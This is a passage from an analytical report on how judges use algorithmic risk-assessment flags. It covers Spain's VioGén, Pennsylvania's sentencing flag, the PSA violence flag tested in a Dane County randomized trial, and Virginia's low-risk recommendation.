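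The court was interpreting Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The reasoning fits VioGén quite well. Article 11 of the police directive uses nearly the same words as Article 22. The gap is also similar, because the ministry knows the formula but leaves the decision to the judge, who can't explain to the man why VioGén flagged him.

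But there are good reasons why the ruling might not apply here. The Council of the EU's *Data protection in law enforcement* explains that the EU gave police and criminal courts separate rules because of the specific nature of their work. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the access rights in the directive do not mention such information, so part of the court's argument about the gap has no direct counterpart there. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's score was automated, whereas a police officer has to interpret the woman's account to complete the VioGén form. And a bad credit score points towards a refusal, while the notice recommends finding out more.

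Even if the ruling carries over, whether a notice counts as a decision depends largely on how strongly judges rely on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks use scores rather than measuring this itself. According to that description, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. There is no comparable finding about Spanish judges, and those interviewed by Martínez Garay and her team seemed to give the risk level only limited weight. On this evidence, a notice to a judge is probably not a decision in the SCHUFA sense.

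The ruling might be more relevant to prosecutors, who are instructed to request a device in flagged cases unless they want the man jailed. Judges can refuse these requests, but if they granted almost all of them, the flag would in effect determine who wears a device. The police are even more like the banks in the SCHUFA case, because the risk level determines how much protection they provide and officers reportedly seldom change that level.

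This matters for the woman as well as the man, because the directive expressly counts victims among the people whose data it protects. If the police give her only basic protection because VioGén rated her case low-risk, that may "significantly affect" her too. A court that agreed would ask which law authorises the automated decision. The current protocol is an instruction from the Secretary of State for Security, not a statute, so the ministry would need to find the authorisation elsewhere.

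### The duty to assess the danger

So far the law has mostly restrained reliance on the tool, but Article 51 of the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women that Spain ratified in 2014, requires all relevant authorities to assess the risk of death, the seriousness of the situation and the risk of repeated violence. They must also consider whether the man has access to firearms, both throughout the investigation and when applying protective measures.

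Directive 2024/1385, an EU law on violence against women, requires the authorities to assess each victim's protection needs individually and as early as possible. The assessment must focus on the danger from the suspect, including any access to weapons, and take account of the victim's own view of the situation. The authorities must review it regularly and take suitable protective measures. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

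Neither law requires or forbids a risk score. VioGén helps Spain fulfil these duties, but a judge can't assume that the police form covers everything. If the man in Zaragoza owned a hunting rifle, it would add no points on the published H-scale, but under the convention it would matter when the judge considers a protection order, whether or not the case is flagged.

She also needs to know enough about this kind of violence to notice what the form does not capture. *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025) reports that the experts who monitor the convention found training for Spanish legal professionals and police insufficient and mostly optional. They also found that some court decisions still reflected stereotypes and a poor understanding of how such violence develops. A judge with those weaknesses could dismiss a justified flag or miss the danger in a file without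 one.

In the flagged Zaragoza case, the judge could meet both sets of duties by asking the officer where the answer about suicide threats came from, questioning the man about it, and ordering the forensic doctor's same-day assessment. If she then grants a protection order, her written reasons should rest on the threats and what the doctor found, so that the man can challenge those reasons. She would still have to ask about the threats if VioGén had not flagged the case.

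## Pennsylvania: a flag that asks the sentencing judge for more information

In Pennsylvania, a judge about to sentence a defendant receives a form based on the state's sentencing guidelines. Since July 2020, software has added the words "Additional Information Recommended" to the form when the defendant's estimated risk of another conviction is unusually high or low. This flag advises the judge to find out more before choosing a sentence. It is the closest American counterpart to VioGén's notice because it recommends an inquiry rather than an outcome, but it comes much later in a case and concerns any new crime, not lethal violence by a partner. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed judges about the flag and found that almost all ignored it.

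### Five proposals

A 2010 law, Act 95, required the state's Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk assessment instrument for use at sentencing. The stated goals were fairer sentences and fewer people in state prisons, according to WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019). Under the law, judges could use the instrument to estimate the risk of a new offence, to decide whether a case needed a fuller assessment, or to find candidates for alternatives to prison.

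The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published five proposals between 2015 and 2019. The third, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), would have given judges much more than a flag. It had ten scales, nine for reoffending in general and one for crimes against a person, and would have required judges to consider a summary of the defendant's risk.

Pruss counted more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, most of them opposed. Critics argued that criminal records reflect unequal policing, so a formula based on them would repeat racial bias. They also feared that a "high risk" label would lead to longer sentences, and that judges would see a person's risk without learning what treatment might reduce it. Probation officers objected to the extra work. *HB1799* (2019), a bill in the Pennsylvania General Assembly, would have repealed the requirement.

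The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing made concessions, which it explains in its fifth proposal, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019). It dropped the scale for crimes against a person because slightly less than 5 percent of offenders committed such a crime again, and the scale produced too many false alarms. It kept gender as a factor, although some critics thought this was unconstitutional. Men reoffended at a rate of 35 percent, compared with 26 percent for women. Without the one point that men receive, the share of women rated high-risk would have risen from 7.9 to 14 percent at the thresholds then proposed.

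A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the instrument and recommended using only its low-risk category. They found that 48 percent of people predicted to be high-risk did not reoffend, while 16 percent of those predicted to be low-risk reoffended. The Commission replied that the instrument had identified 77 percent of the people who reoffended. But these figures seem to come from a version that divided 45,852 people into two nearly equal groups, so they do not show how accurate the flag is, which marks only people at the two ends of the scale.

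The Commission kept the high-risk category but raised its threshold from 10 to 12 points, which left about 4 percent of offenders in it. The higher threshold makes a high-risk rating more reliable, but the flag then misses most of the people who reoffend. About 34 percent of the sample reoffended, so even if everyone in the high-risk group committed another crime, the group would include at most about 12 percent of reoffenders (0.04 ÷ 0.34).

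The Pennsylvania Bar Association voted unanimously against the instrument but suggested that it could be useful if probation offices prepared reports on their own initiative and judges never saw the risk assessment. The Commission adopted only half of this idea. It removed the score and the risk labels from the judge's papers but still put a notation on the judge's form and left it to the judge to request the report.

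The Commission approved the instrument by seven votes to two on 5 September 2019, according to Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The approved version was much weaker than the earlier drafts. A Philadelphia organiser who had campaigned against the instrument told reporters that the final version would be "considerably less damaging".

### What the judge sees

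Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1* lists seven factors: age, gender, number of earlier convictions, types of earlier convictions, type of current offence, whether the defendant has several current convictions, and any juvenile record that counts under the guidelines. The software takes this information from court and Commission databases and adds up the points, giving a score from 0 to 18. Unlike VioGén, it doesn't rely on an officer to judge such things as whether a man is unusually jealous.

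| Score | Category | Share of offenders | Recommendation on the judge's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Low risk | 18% | Additional information |
| 5 to 11 | Typical risk | 78% | None |
| 12 to 18 | High risk | 4% | Additional information |

Age has a large effect on the score. A 20-year-old woman with no earlier convictions gets five points for her age, so she cannot be low-risk. Her form has no flag unless other factors add at least seven points, which would make her high-risk. A 55-year-old man gets no points for his age and one for being male. He is low-risk, and his form has the flag, unless other factors add at least four points.

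The flag can therefore conflict with an older court rule. Under that rule, judges may order a pre-sentence report, which describes the offence and the defendant's character, for any defendant. They must explain on the record why they did not order one if the defendant is under 21, is a first-time offender, or could go to prison for a year or more. The young woman meets two of these conditions, but the flag would probably draw the judge's attention to the older man instead.

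*Section 305.5* of the Pennsylvania Code confirms that the form does not reveal the risk category. Judges may guess, and one told Pruss that the words "Additional Information" could raise concern about how dangerous the defendant is. A judge who assumes a flagged defendant is high-risk would usually be wrong, because 18 of every 22 people flagged (82 percent) are low-risk. A judge who has read the defendant's record could often work out whether the flag means high or low risk, but one who reads every flag as a warning might treat low-risk people more harshly. The Commission explicitly rejects any use of the instrument to increase punishment.

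In Spain, an unflagged VioGén case has a below-average risk of ending in a killing, but an unflagged defendant in Pennsylvania has a typical risk of reoffending, which is roughly one in three within three years. The Pennsylvania Code nevertheless lists helping judges decide whether to do without a pre-sentence report as one of the instrument's purposes. A judge who skips the report because no flag appeared would be using the instrument as intended, even if the report would have revealed a serious drug problem.

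### Fifteen judges

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges, three probation officers, and four current or former members of the Commission's staff. Her paper gives the total as 23, but these groups add up to 22. The judges came from five of the state's 67 counties, and nine of them were from Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two largest. Two consultants from a group that campaigns against life imprisonment, one of whom had been in prison, helped her choose the questions. Pruss discloses that she takes part in campaigns against this kind of technology.

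Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. All but two misunderstood it in some way. Some thought it displayed a score, or that they had to do something to generate the result. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county used such an instrument.

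Judges most often ignored the flag because they found it unhelpful. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and others almost never, and none wanted to change their practice. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful. In many counties, including the two largest, the reports contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant. Judges told Pruss that a report had never dramatically changed their mind about a sentence.

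Fifteen interviews are enough to show that a flag can fail in this way, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Even if Pruss had chosen the judges at random, finding two users among 15 would be consistent with a usage rate of anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent among all judges. She contacted 86 judges, and some who agreed to talk referred her to others. She argues that her sample probably overrepresents judges interested in risk assessment, which would make actual use even lower. This is convincing, especially since some judges declined an interview because they knew nothing about the instrument. But the result might be different in a small county with unusually good reports.

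Interviews are less useful for measuring the flag's effect on sentences, which requires comparing decisions. A judge who says the flag made no difference may be mistaken, and one who never looks at it cannot know what they would have decided if they had.

### The Commission's own data

*Section 305.2* of the Pennsylvania Code requires the Commission to publish an analysis of sentencing patterns and racial impact after the instrument's first year. Pruss cites an initial analysis the Commission presented in 2021, which found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered pre-sentence reports and no impact on sentencing. This supports what the judges told her without relying on their memories.

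An unchanged overall rate could still hide a shift toward flagged cases. Suppose judges order reports in 300 of 1,000 cases, including 66 of the 220 that qualify for a flag. After courts start using the flag, judges order reports in 106 of those 220 cases and 194 of the others. The total is still 300, but the rate in flagged cases has risen from 30 to 48 percent. The interviews make such a large shift unlikely, since none of the judges wanted to change their habits. Courts were also dealing with the pandemic when the instrument came into use, so a simple comparison of the years before and after could overstate or understate the flag's effect.

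Pennsylvania is well placed to do better. The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.3* requires judges in flagged cases to record on the form whether they received and considered additional information, and the form goes to the Commission electronically. Researchers could check whether the share of cases with a report changes suddenly between scores of 4 and 5, and between 11 and 12. The result would be more reliable than a similar comparison in Spain, because judges in Pennsylvania do not see the score and software calculates it from official records, which leaves much less room to push a case over a threshold.

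The Commission must also revalidate the instrument every three years, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Reports and Publications* lists a revalidation. Revalidation checks whether the risk score still predicts new convictions, so a score can pass even if no judge has ever noticed the flag.

The basic design has changed little since. In November 2024 the Pennsylvania Code still had the same thresholds and notation, and in 2026 the 2010 requirement remained in Pennsylvania Statutes' *§ 2154.7*. The Commission has also worked on a tool closer in subject to VioGén. Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* says the Commission chose ODARA, a Canadian scale for domestic assault, as a model for pretrial decisions. The Commission recommended the scale in 2020 and again in 2023, but said the legislature would have to amend the law before the Commission could help courts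 introduce it.

### Why judges ignored it

One explanation is that judges were protecting their own judgment. One judge said within seconds of the start of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". About half worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity, and seven considered their own sentencing better than that of other judges. Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, though none thought this applied to them.

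Judges' desire to defend their independence seems to be only a small part of the explanation. Most of the judges followed the sentencing guidelines, which limit their freedom much more than a suggestion to order a report does. A narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Four were outspoken supporters of other risk tools, but only one of them regularly consulted this one. If judges had mainly been defending their independence, the supporters of risk assessment should have used this tool much more.

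The other explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that the flag did not reach judges or recommended something of little use to them. The Commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic disrupted the information campaign. One judge was attending an online course in the background while talking to Pruss, so training might not have helped much anyway.

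The flag also gave judges very little information, because after years of objections the Commission had removed the risk labels and the details of the calculation to protect defendants from prejudice. That may well have been the right choice, but it meant judges received a recommendation without a reason to follow it. Over half of them would have preferred other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending, how the instrument had reached its result, or whether the risk was high or low.

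It is less clear whether counties could have supplied the reports. The Commission estimated that the instrument would flag about 9,750 cases a year, about 1,000 of which ended in state prison, and would increase the number of assessments by only 11 percent. That percentage seems to assume that counties would have assessed the other 8,750 people after sentencing anyway and could do the same work earlier. All but two counties used such assessments, but work before sentencing has a tighter deadline, and the state provided no extra money for it. One probation officer had feared a large number of requests and was relieved not to receive them. Prosecutors in Spain blamed a lack of staff for the scarcity of forensic assessments, but judges in Pennsylvania did not request the reports, so the state never found out whether its counties could produce them.

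Delay did discourage judges, however. A report can take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". For a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence, the wait could be longer than the punishment. Ignoring the flag in such a case is sensible, and an evaluation that counted it as noncompliance would be unfair to the judge.

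Pruss attributes the non-use to county habits, the weakening of the instrument, and poor communication with judges, more than to distrust of algorithms. Her interviews support this, but they cannot show how much each cause contributed. A judge who dislikes formulas has little reason to learn where the recommendation is on the form, so ignorance may partly result from distrust.

She also uses the case to argue for abolishing risk assessment instruments, because they take scarce resources to develop and have not shown benefits in practice. The argument is strong against this instrument, since the Commission spent nearly a decade on something most judges in her study didn't use. It is weaker against flags in general, because this one encouraged judges to order a report that many of them considered worthless even when they got it.

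Two experiments could separate the explanations. The Commission could print the recommendation at the top of the form in half the flagged cases, chosen at random. If judges ordered no more reports in those cases than in the rest, poor visibility was not the main obstacle. The Commission could also try the Bar Association's idea in a few counties by sending the flag to the probation office, which would prepare a report without waiting for a request. Judges would have the information whether or not they had noticed a flag, and the Commission could see whether the information changed any sentences and whether the extra work really came to 11 percent.

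## The violence flag in American bail hearings

Most of the judges Pruss interviewed in Pennsylvania had overlooked their flag. Dane County, Wisconsin, made a different flag much harder to overlook. Staff handed it to the court on paper at bail hearings and brought it up if nobody else did. For two and a half years, they withheld the paper in a random half of cases so researchers could measure the flag's effect.

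The flag is part of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that estimates how defendants will behave if a court releases them before trial. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags defendants with a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. By 2020 dozens of jurisdictions used the PSA, including three entire states, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020).

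### Seven points, with the threshold at four

A charitable foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid for the tool's development. Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that researchers chose nine factors after analysing 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. All nine come from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, so nobody has to interview the defendant. The official scoring guide, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), publishes every point. These are the ones for the flag:

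| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| The current charge is for a violent offence | 2 |
| The current charge is violent and the defendant is 20 or younger | 1 more |
| Another charge was pending at the time of the arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violence | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |

The maximum is seven points, and the flag appears at four. Suppose police arrest two men for the same assault. Each has a theft charge pending and no convictions, but one is 20 and the other has just turned 21. The younger man gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points and a flag. The older man gets 2 + 1 = 3 points and no flag. Both score 2 for the risk of missing court and 4 for the risk of a new arrest, so a judge comparing their reports would see no difference except the flag, which is due to their ages.

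A first arrest cannot trigger the flag, however brutal the attack, because the flag requires four points and a violent charge adds at most three. The husband in the Sanlúcar case, who had no criminal record, would almost certainly not have been flagged. A judge can therefore learn very little about a defendant without a record from the absence of this flag. A defendant whose current charge is not violent can reach four points only with another pending charge and at least three convictions for violence.

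The points and the threshold do not seem to have changed since. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) describes its changes as clarifications, for instance that the tool is for people aged 18 and over. The organisation's current software, the *PSA Scoring App*, still produces two scores and a possible flag. Its *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to alter the points or the threshold and requires reports to show only whether the flag is present, so a judge can't tell a defendant with four points from one with seven.

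The list of offences that count as violent is easier to update. In September 2025, California got a new version, CPOC's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025). It requires courts to use the PSA's definition of violence, even where state law defines it differently.

### Odd and even case numbers

In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds the first hearing, usually within about two days of the arrest. It lasts three to seven minutes. The commissioner mainly chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before being released. The county doesn't use Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail because it is too burdensome, so a commissioner who wants to keep a defendant in jail sets a high cash bail.

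The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School designed the trial with the county. The commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each received a printout if the case number was even, and the software blocked printing if it was odd. Everybody in the courtroom could see the case number and notice a mistake, and no official could think of a way to manipulate the number.

The printout contained the two scores, the flag and the criminal history behind them. It also included a recommendation on bail and supervision from the Decision-Making Framework, a set of rules that each county adapts to its own laws, policies and resources. The commissioner often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the recommendation, even though they had usually received the printout only minutes earlier.

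The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years. Greiner and colleagues' interim report covers the first year, with 2,262 cases split evenly between the two groups. The groups were very similar. The average age was 33.8 with the printout and 33.6 without it, and about 70 percent of cases in each group involved a felony, the more serious class of crime.

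One weakness is that the county assigned hearings, not people, to the two groups. A man arrested twice could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next, when the commissioner might still remember his record. Jason Hanson, who conducted the vast majority of the hearings, also said he got better at guessing what a missing printout would have contained. Both problems would make the printout's effect look smaller than it was. The lab has since started three trials in another state that assign people instead.

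### Different bail, same outcomes

The printout did change decisions. In the final results, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise, defendants with higher scores received cash bail more often when the commissioner had the printout, and defendants with lower scores received it less often. The effects were modest. This is what happened to defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest:

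| Decision | With printout | Without printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no measurable effect on what defendants did next. Police arrested 28 percent of defendants in the printout group for a new crime before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

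Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those scored as high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those scored as low risk, and the pattern was similar for new arrests and violent arrests.

The second explanation is that bail itself hardly affects behaviour. The team estimates that the choice between a signature bond and low cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants, who would misbehave on the bond but not on cash bail.

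If that estimate is right, even a much larger trial would have found no effect. Among defendants who scored 5, about 13 in 100 got cash bail instead of a signature bond because of the printout. If bail deterred 5 percent of those defendants, the printout would have prevented misconduct in 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.65 percent of cases, or about 1 in 150. A trial would need more than 70,000 cases in each group to detect a fall of that size from a starting rate of 27 percent.

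In the trial, a modest change in bail decisions had no visible effect on crime in one county, where changing bail may not have been the right way to reduce it. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a risk assessment can prevent crime. In the first year's data, bail also varied much less from case to case when the commissioner had the printout. Treating defendants more consistently could be a benefit even if crime stays the same, provided that the standard is a good one.

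Hanson had expected more from the PSA. He called it the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. In December 2019 he told the researchers he would be "astonished" if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail.

The county didn't wait for the results either. More than seven months before the interim report, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo dated 20 December 2019, announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020.

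### The judge, the printout and the formula

A commissioner who follows the recommendations more often may make better or worse decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines this question using interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the trial. It counts two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

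The second mistake is hard to count because nobody can observe how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment lets researchers compare how often the mistake occurs in two groups without identifying the individual cases. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would behave well on a signature bond. The researchers don't know this number, but they know it should be about the same in both groups. If 600 defendants in the group without the printout receive a signature bond and behave well, and only 590 do in the group with it, then the printout has caused 10 more defendants to receive cash bail unnecessarily.

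In symbols, let G be the number of defendants who receive a signature bond and behave well, and U the number of unnecessary cash bails. Since G + U is the same in both groups,

U(with printout) − U(without printout) = G(without printout) − G(with printout)

Everything on the right-hand side is observable. The researchers found no significant change in either kind of mistake, or in their total. The table shows how often the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation, which staff calculated for every case whether or not they printed it.

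| Recommendation and decision | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Recommendation cash bail, decision signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Recommendation signature bond, decision cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The commissioner's decisions matched the printout's recommendations in about 70 percent of cases when he did not see the printout and 75.5 percent when he did. He imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so the printout changed who received cash bail rather than how many people did. When the printout he saw recommended cash bail, he imposed it only about half the time.

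The calculation assumes that the printout could affect a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision, which may not be quite true. Greiner and colleagues report that the county's supervision office generally followed the recommended level of supervision when there was a printout and used its own judgement otherwise. The commissioner also usually mentioned the printout aloud in front of the defendant. The resulting error is probably small, because the two groups' outcomes were so similar.

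Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the recommendations would have performed without a judge. No group in the trial worked that way, so they could only give a range. When the commissioner gave a signature bond, the researchers could see whether the defendant behaved well, even if the tool had recommended cash bail. But they couldn't see how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on the signature bond the tool recommended, so they calculated the best and worst possible results.

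Even with this uncertainty, following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in a quarter. Llama 3, an open language model that newer systems have surpassed, also made harsher decisions than the commissioner when the researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant.

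A harsher tool makes more mistakes of this kind almost by definition. The base rate for violent arrests was only 5 percent, so most of the cash bail the tool recommended would be unnecessary if preventing violence were the only aim. The county could have made the tool look better by setting its framework to recommend cash bail less often.

The comparison also depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent arrests, the commissioner's own decisions were clearly better than the tool's if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing somebody who is then arrested for violence. The tool was never clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. But many people would say that one violent crime is worse than ten unnecessary cash bails, which puts the ratio below 0.1, where neither the commissioner's decisions nor the tool's were clearly better.

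A deeper problem is how the method defines a correct decision. It counts cash bail as correct for any defendant who would commit a new crime on a signature bond, even one who would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only how defendants would behave on a signature bond. If bail deters only 5 percent of defendants, most of these "correct" cash bail decisions prevented no crime.

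### The flag on its own

None of these results measures the flag's separate effect, because the trial randomized the whole printout. That effect was probably smaller still. Hanson read the score for missing court first, then looked for pending cases, then read the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the flag because he doubted that a yes-or-no mark separated defendants well. He also questioned its definition of violence, which he understood to cover laws with words such as "shove" but not firing a gun into a building. Nicholas McNamara was one of the few judges who consulted the printouts when reviewing bail later. He largely ignored the flag because he didn't know how it was calculated, though the points were public and a few lines on the printout could have explained them.

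Wisconsin law gave the commissioner a better reason to ignore the violence flag when setting bail. He may set the amount only as high as necessary to make the defendant return to court. The risk of violence can justify other conditions, such as an order to stay away from the victim, but not a higher amount. The flag may therefore have been more useful for deciding those conditions, which Ben-Michael and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

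The trial data could still provide a rough test. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that commissioners with the printout order 30 percent of defendants who score three points to stay away from somebody, and 45 percent of those who score four. Without the printout, the figures are 30 and 38 percent. The increase of 8 percentage points without the printout must come from the facts of the cases. With the printout the increase is 15, and the additional 7 would combine the effect of the flag with that of the framework's recommendation, which partly depends on the flag. A cleaner trial would print the flag in only half of the cases that qualify and leave the rest of the printout unchanged.

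One result suggests that the flag could help decide when to show the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the combinations of scores at which seeing the printout reduced mistakes about new arrests. Their best rule was to show it only when both scores were relatively high and the flag was present. Compared with never showing the printout, this rule would prevent only about one mistake in 100 cases, and the researchers present their analysis as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final result.

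*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), another paper from the team, examines whether four points is the right threshold. Every defendant with four points is flagged, so there is no data on what happens when such a defendant has no flag. The paper therefore assumes that the flag's effects change only gradually from one point total to the next. This gives a range of possible effects for each threshold, and the method chooses the threshold whose worst possible result is best. It keeps the existing threshold if the evidence is too uncertain to justify a change.

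The threshold depends on how bad a new violent arrest is compared with a flag, counting any harm the flag does by leading to a harsher decision. If the arrest is between 1 and 11 times as bad, the method raises the threshold from four points to six, which removes 95 percent of the flags. A defendant aged 21 or over would then be flagged only with a violent charge, a pending charge and at least three convictions for violence. If the arrest is at least 11 times as bad, the threshold stays at four.

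At a ratio of 11, flagging 100 people does as much harm as about nine violent arrests. The method keeps the threshold at four for ratios of 11 and above because it can't rule out that the flags prevent that many arrests, not because there is evidence that they do. If a flag only leads the judge to spend another minute on the file, it does little harm, and the ratio is surely far above 11. If it often leads to jail, a lower ratio is more reasonable and the case for fewer flags is much stronger.

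### When judges override the recommendation

In Dane County, the commissioner did at least as well as the tool when he departed from it. But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges in another American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random, meaning that 100 people released against the recommendation would misbehave as often as 100 people drawn by lot from the same risk group.

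The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The data in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* start in October 2016. Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants. The paper relies on this instead of a randomized trial, using the lenient judge's cases to show how some of the people the strict judge detained would have behaved.

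The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. As Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, Angelova and her co-authors measure misconduct among the people judges release, while the Dane County analysis also counts unnecessary cash bail as a mistake. The cities, judges and rules also differed. Because one commissioner held nearly all the Dane County hearings, the trial's results may mostly reflect that person's decisions, and he or she could be as good as the best tenth of judges in the other city.

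A flag that calls for a closer look is useful only if the judge learns something from looking, and most of the judges in this study seem to have added nothing to the algorithm's predictions. That is a reason to prefer a flag that brings new evidence, such as a forensic assessment, over one that only prompts the judge to think harder about the same file.

More recent work has not changed the overall picture. A revised version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. However, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a larger effect in borderline bail cases in Kentucky.

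Judges can follow a tool more closely when they have a reason to. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants, as the algorithm recommended, just before the vote, then returned to their usual habits shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, which suggests that persuading judges to override the algorithm less often may not bring large gains.

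## Virginia and Kentucky: recommendations attached to a risk category

When a judge in Virginia sentences someone for theft, the cover sheet may have a tick next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The tick means that the defendant has a low risk score and the state recommends probation or less time in jail. In Kentucky, a 2011 law recommended release without money bail for people in the low and moderate risk categories. These two recommendations concern the decision itself, while Pennsylvania's flag only advises the judge to find out more. Researchers have studied both recommendations over several years, long enough to see whether judges kept responding.

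### A tick for the lowest-risk quarter

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the legislature also set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The state's Criminal Sentencing Commission developed a risk score to select them, and courts throughout Virginia began using it on 1 July 2002.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019) describe Virginia's worksheet in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. A prosecutor or probation officer fills it in after the conviction. It is for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no record of violence and would otherwise face jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. The score estimates the risk of another felony conviction within three years from the person's criminal record, offence, age, gender, job and marital status. Being under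 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison add nine.

The Commission set the threshold so that the 25 percent of defendants with the lowest scores fell below it. It based the threshold on a target for prison beds rather than a decision about how much risk was acceptable. The worksheet shows the judge that a low-risk defendant scored lower than others, but not how likely that defendant is to reoffend.

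Virginia judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. The tick adds the alternative punishment to the sentences that need no explanation, which still include the original range. A judge can therefore follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason.

### How often judges followed the recommendation

Judges gave an alternative punishment to 44 percent of defendants with a tick and 16 percent of those without one. But judges might have been more lenient towards low-scoring defendants even without the tick.

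Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared defendants just below the threshold with those just above it. Those who barely qualified for a tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Defendants' ages, recent convictions, offences and recommended sentences did not change abruptly at the threshold, so widespread manipulation of the scores is unlikely and the tick probably caused the differences.

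To test whether the worksheet reduced imprisonment overall, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after July 2002 for eligible and ineligible defendants. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) reports a version of this comparison with 64,594 convictions. Incarceration rose by 1 percentage point more among eligible defendants than among ineligible ones, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The true effect may be zero, but the large fall the legislature wanted is very unlikely. New felony convictions rose by 0.8 points more among eligible defendants, which could also be chance.

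These figures measure the effect of introducing the worksheet, not the effect of a judge reading it. Officials completed it in only about 70 percent of the cases that seemed eligible, although some of the rest were probably ineligible for reasons the data didn't show. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence often agree on the sentence in advance, so prosecutors made some of the decisions attributed to judges.

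### When the box is empty

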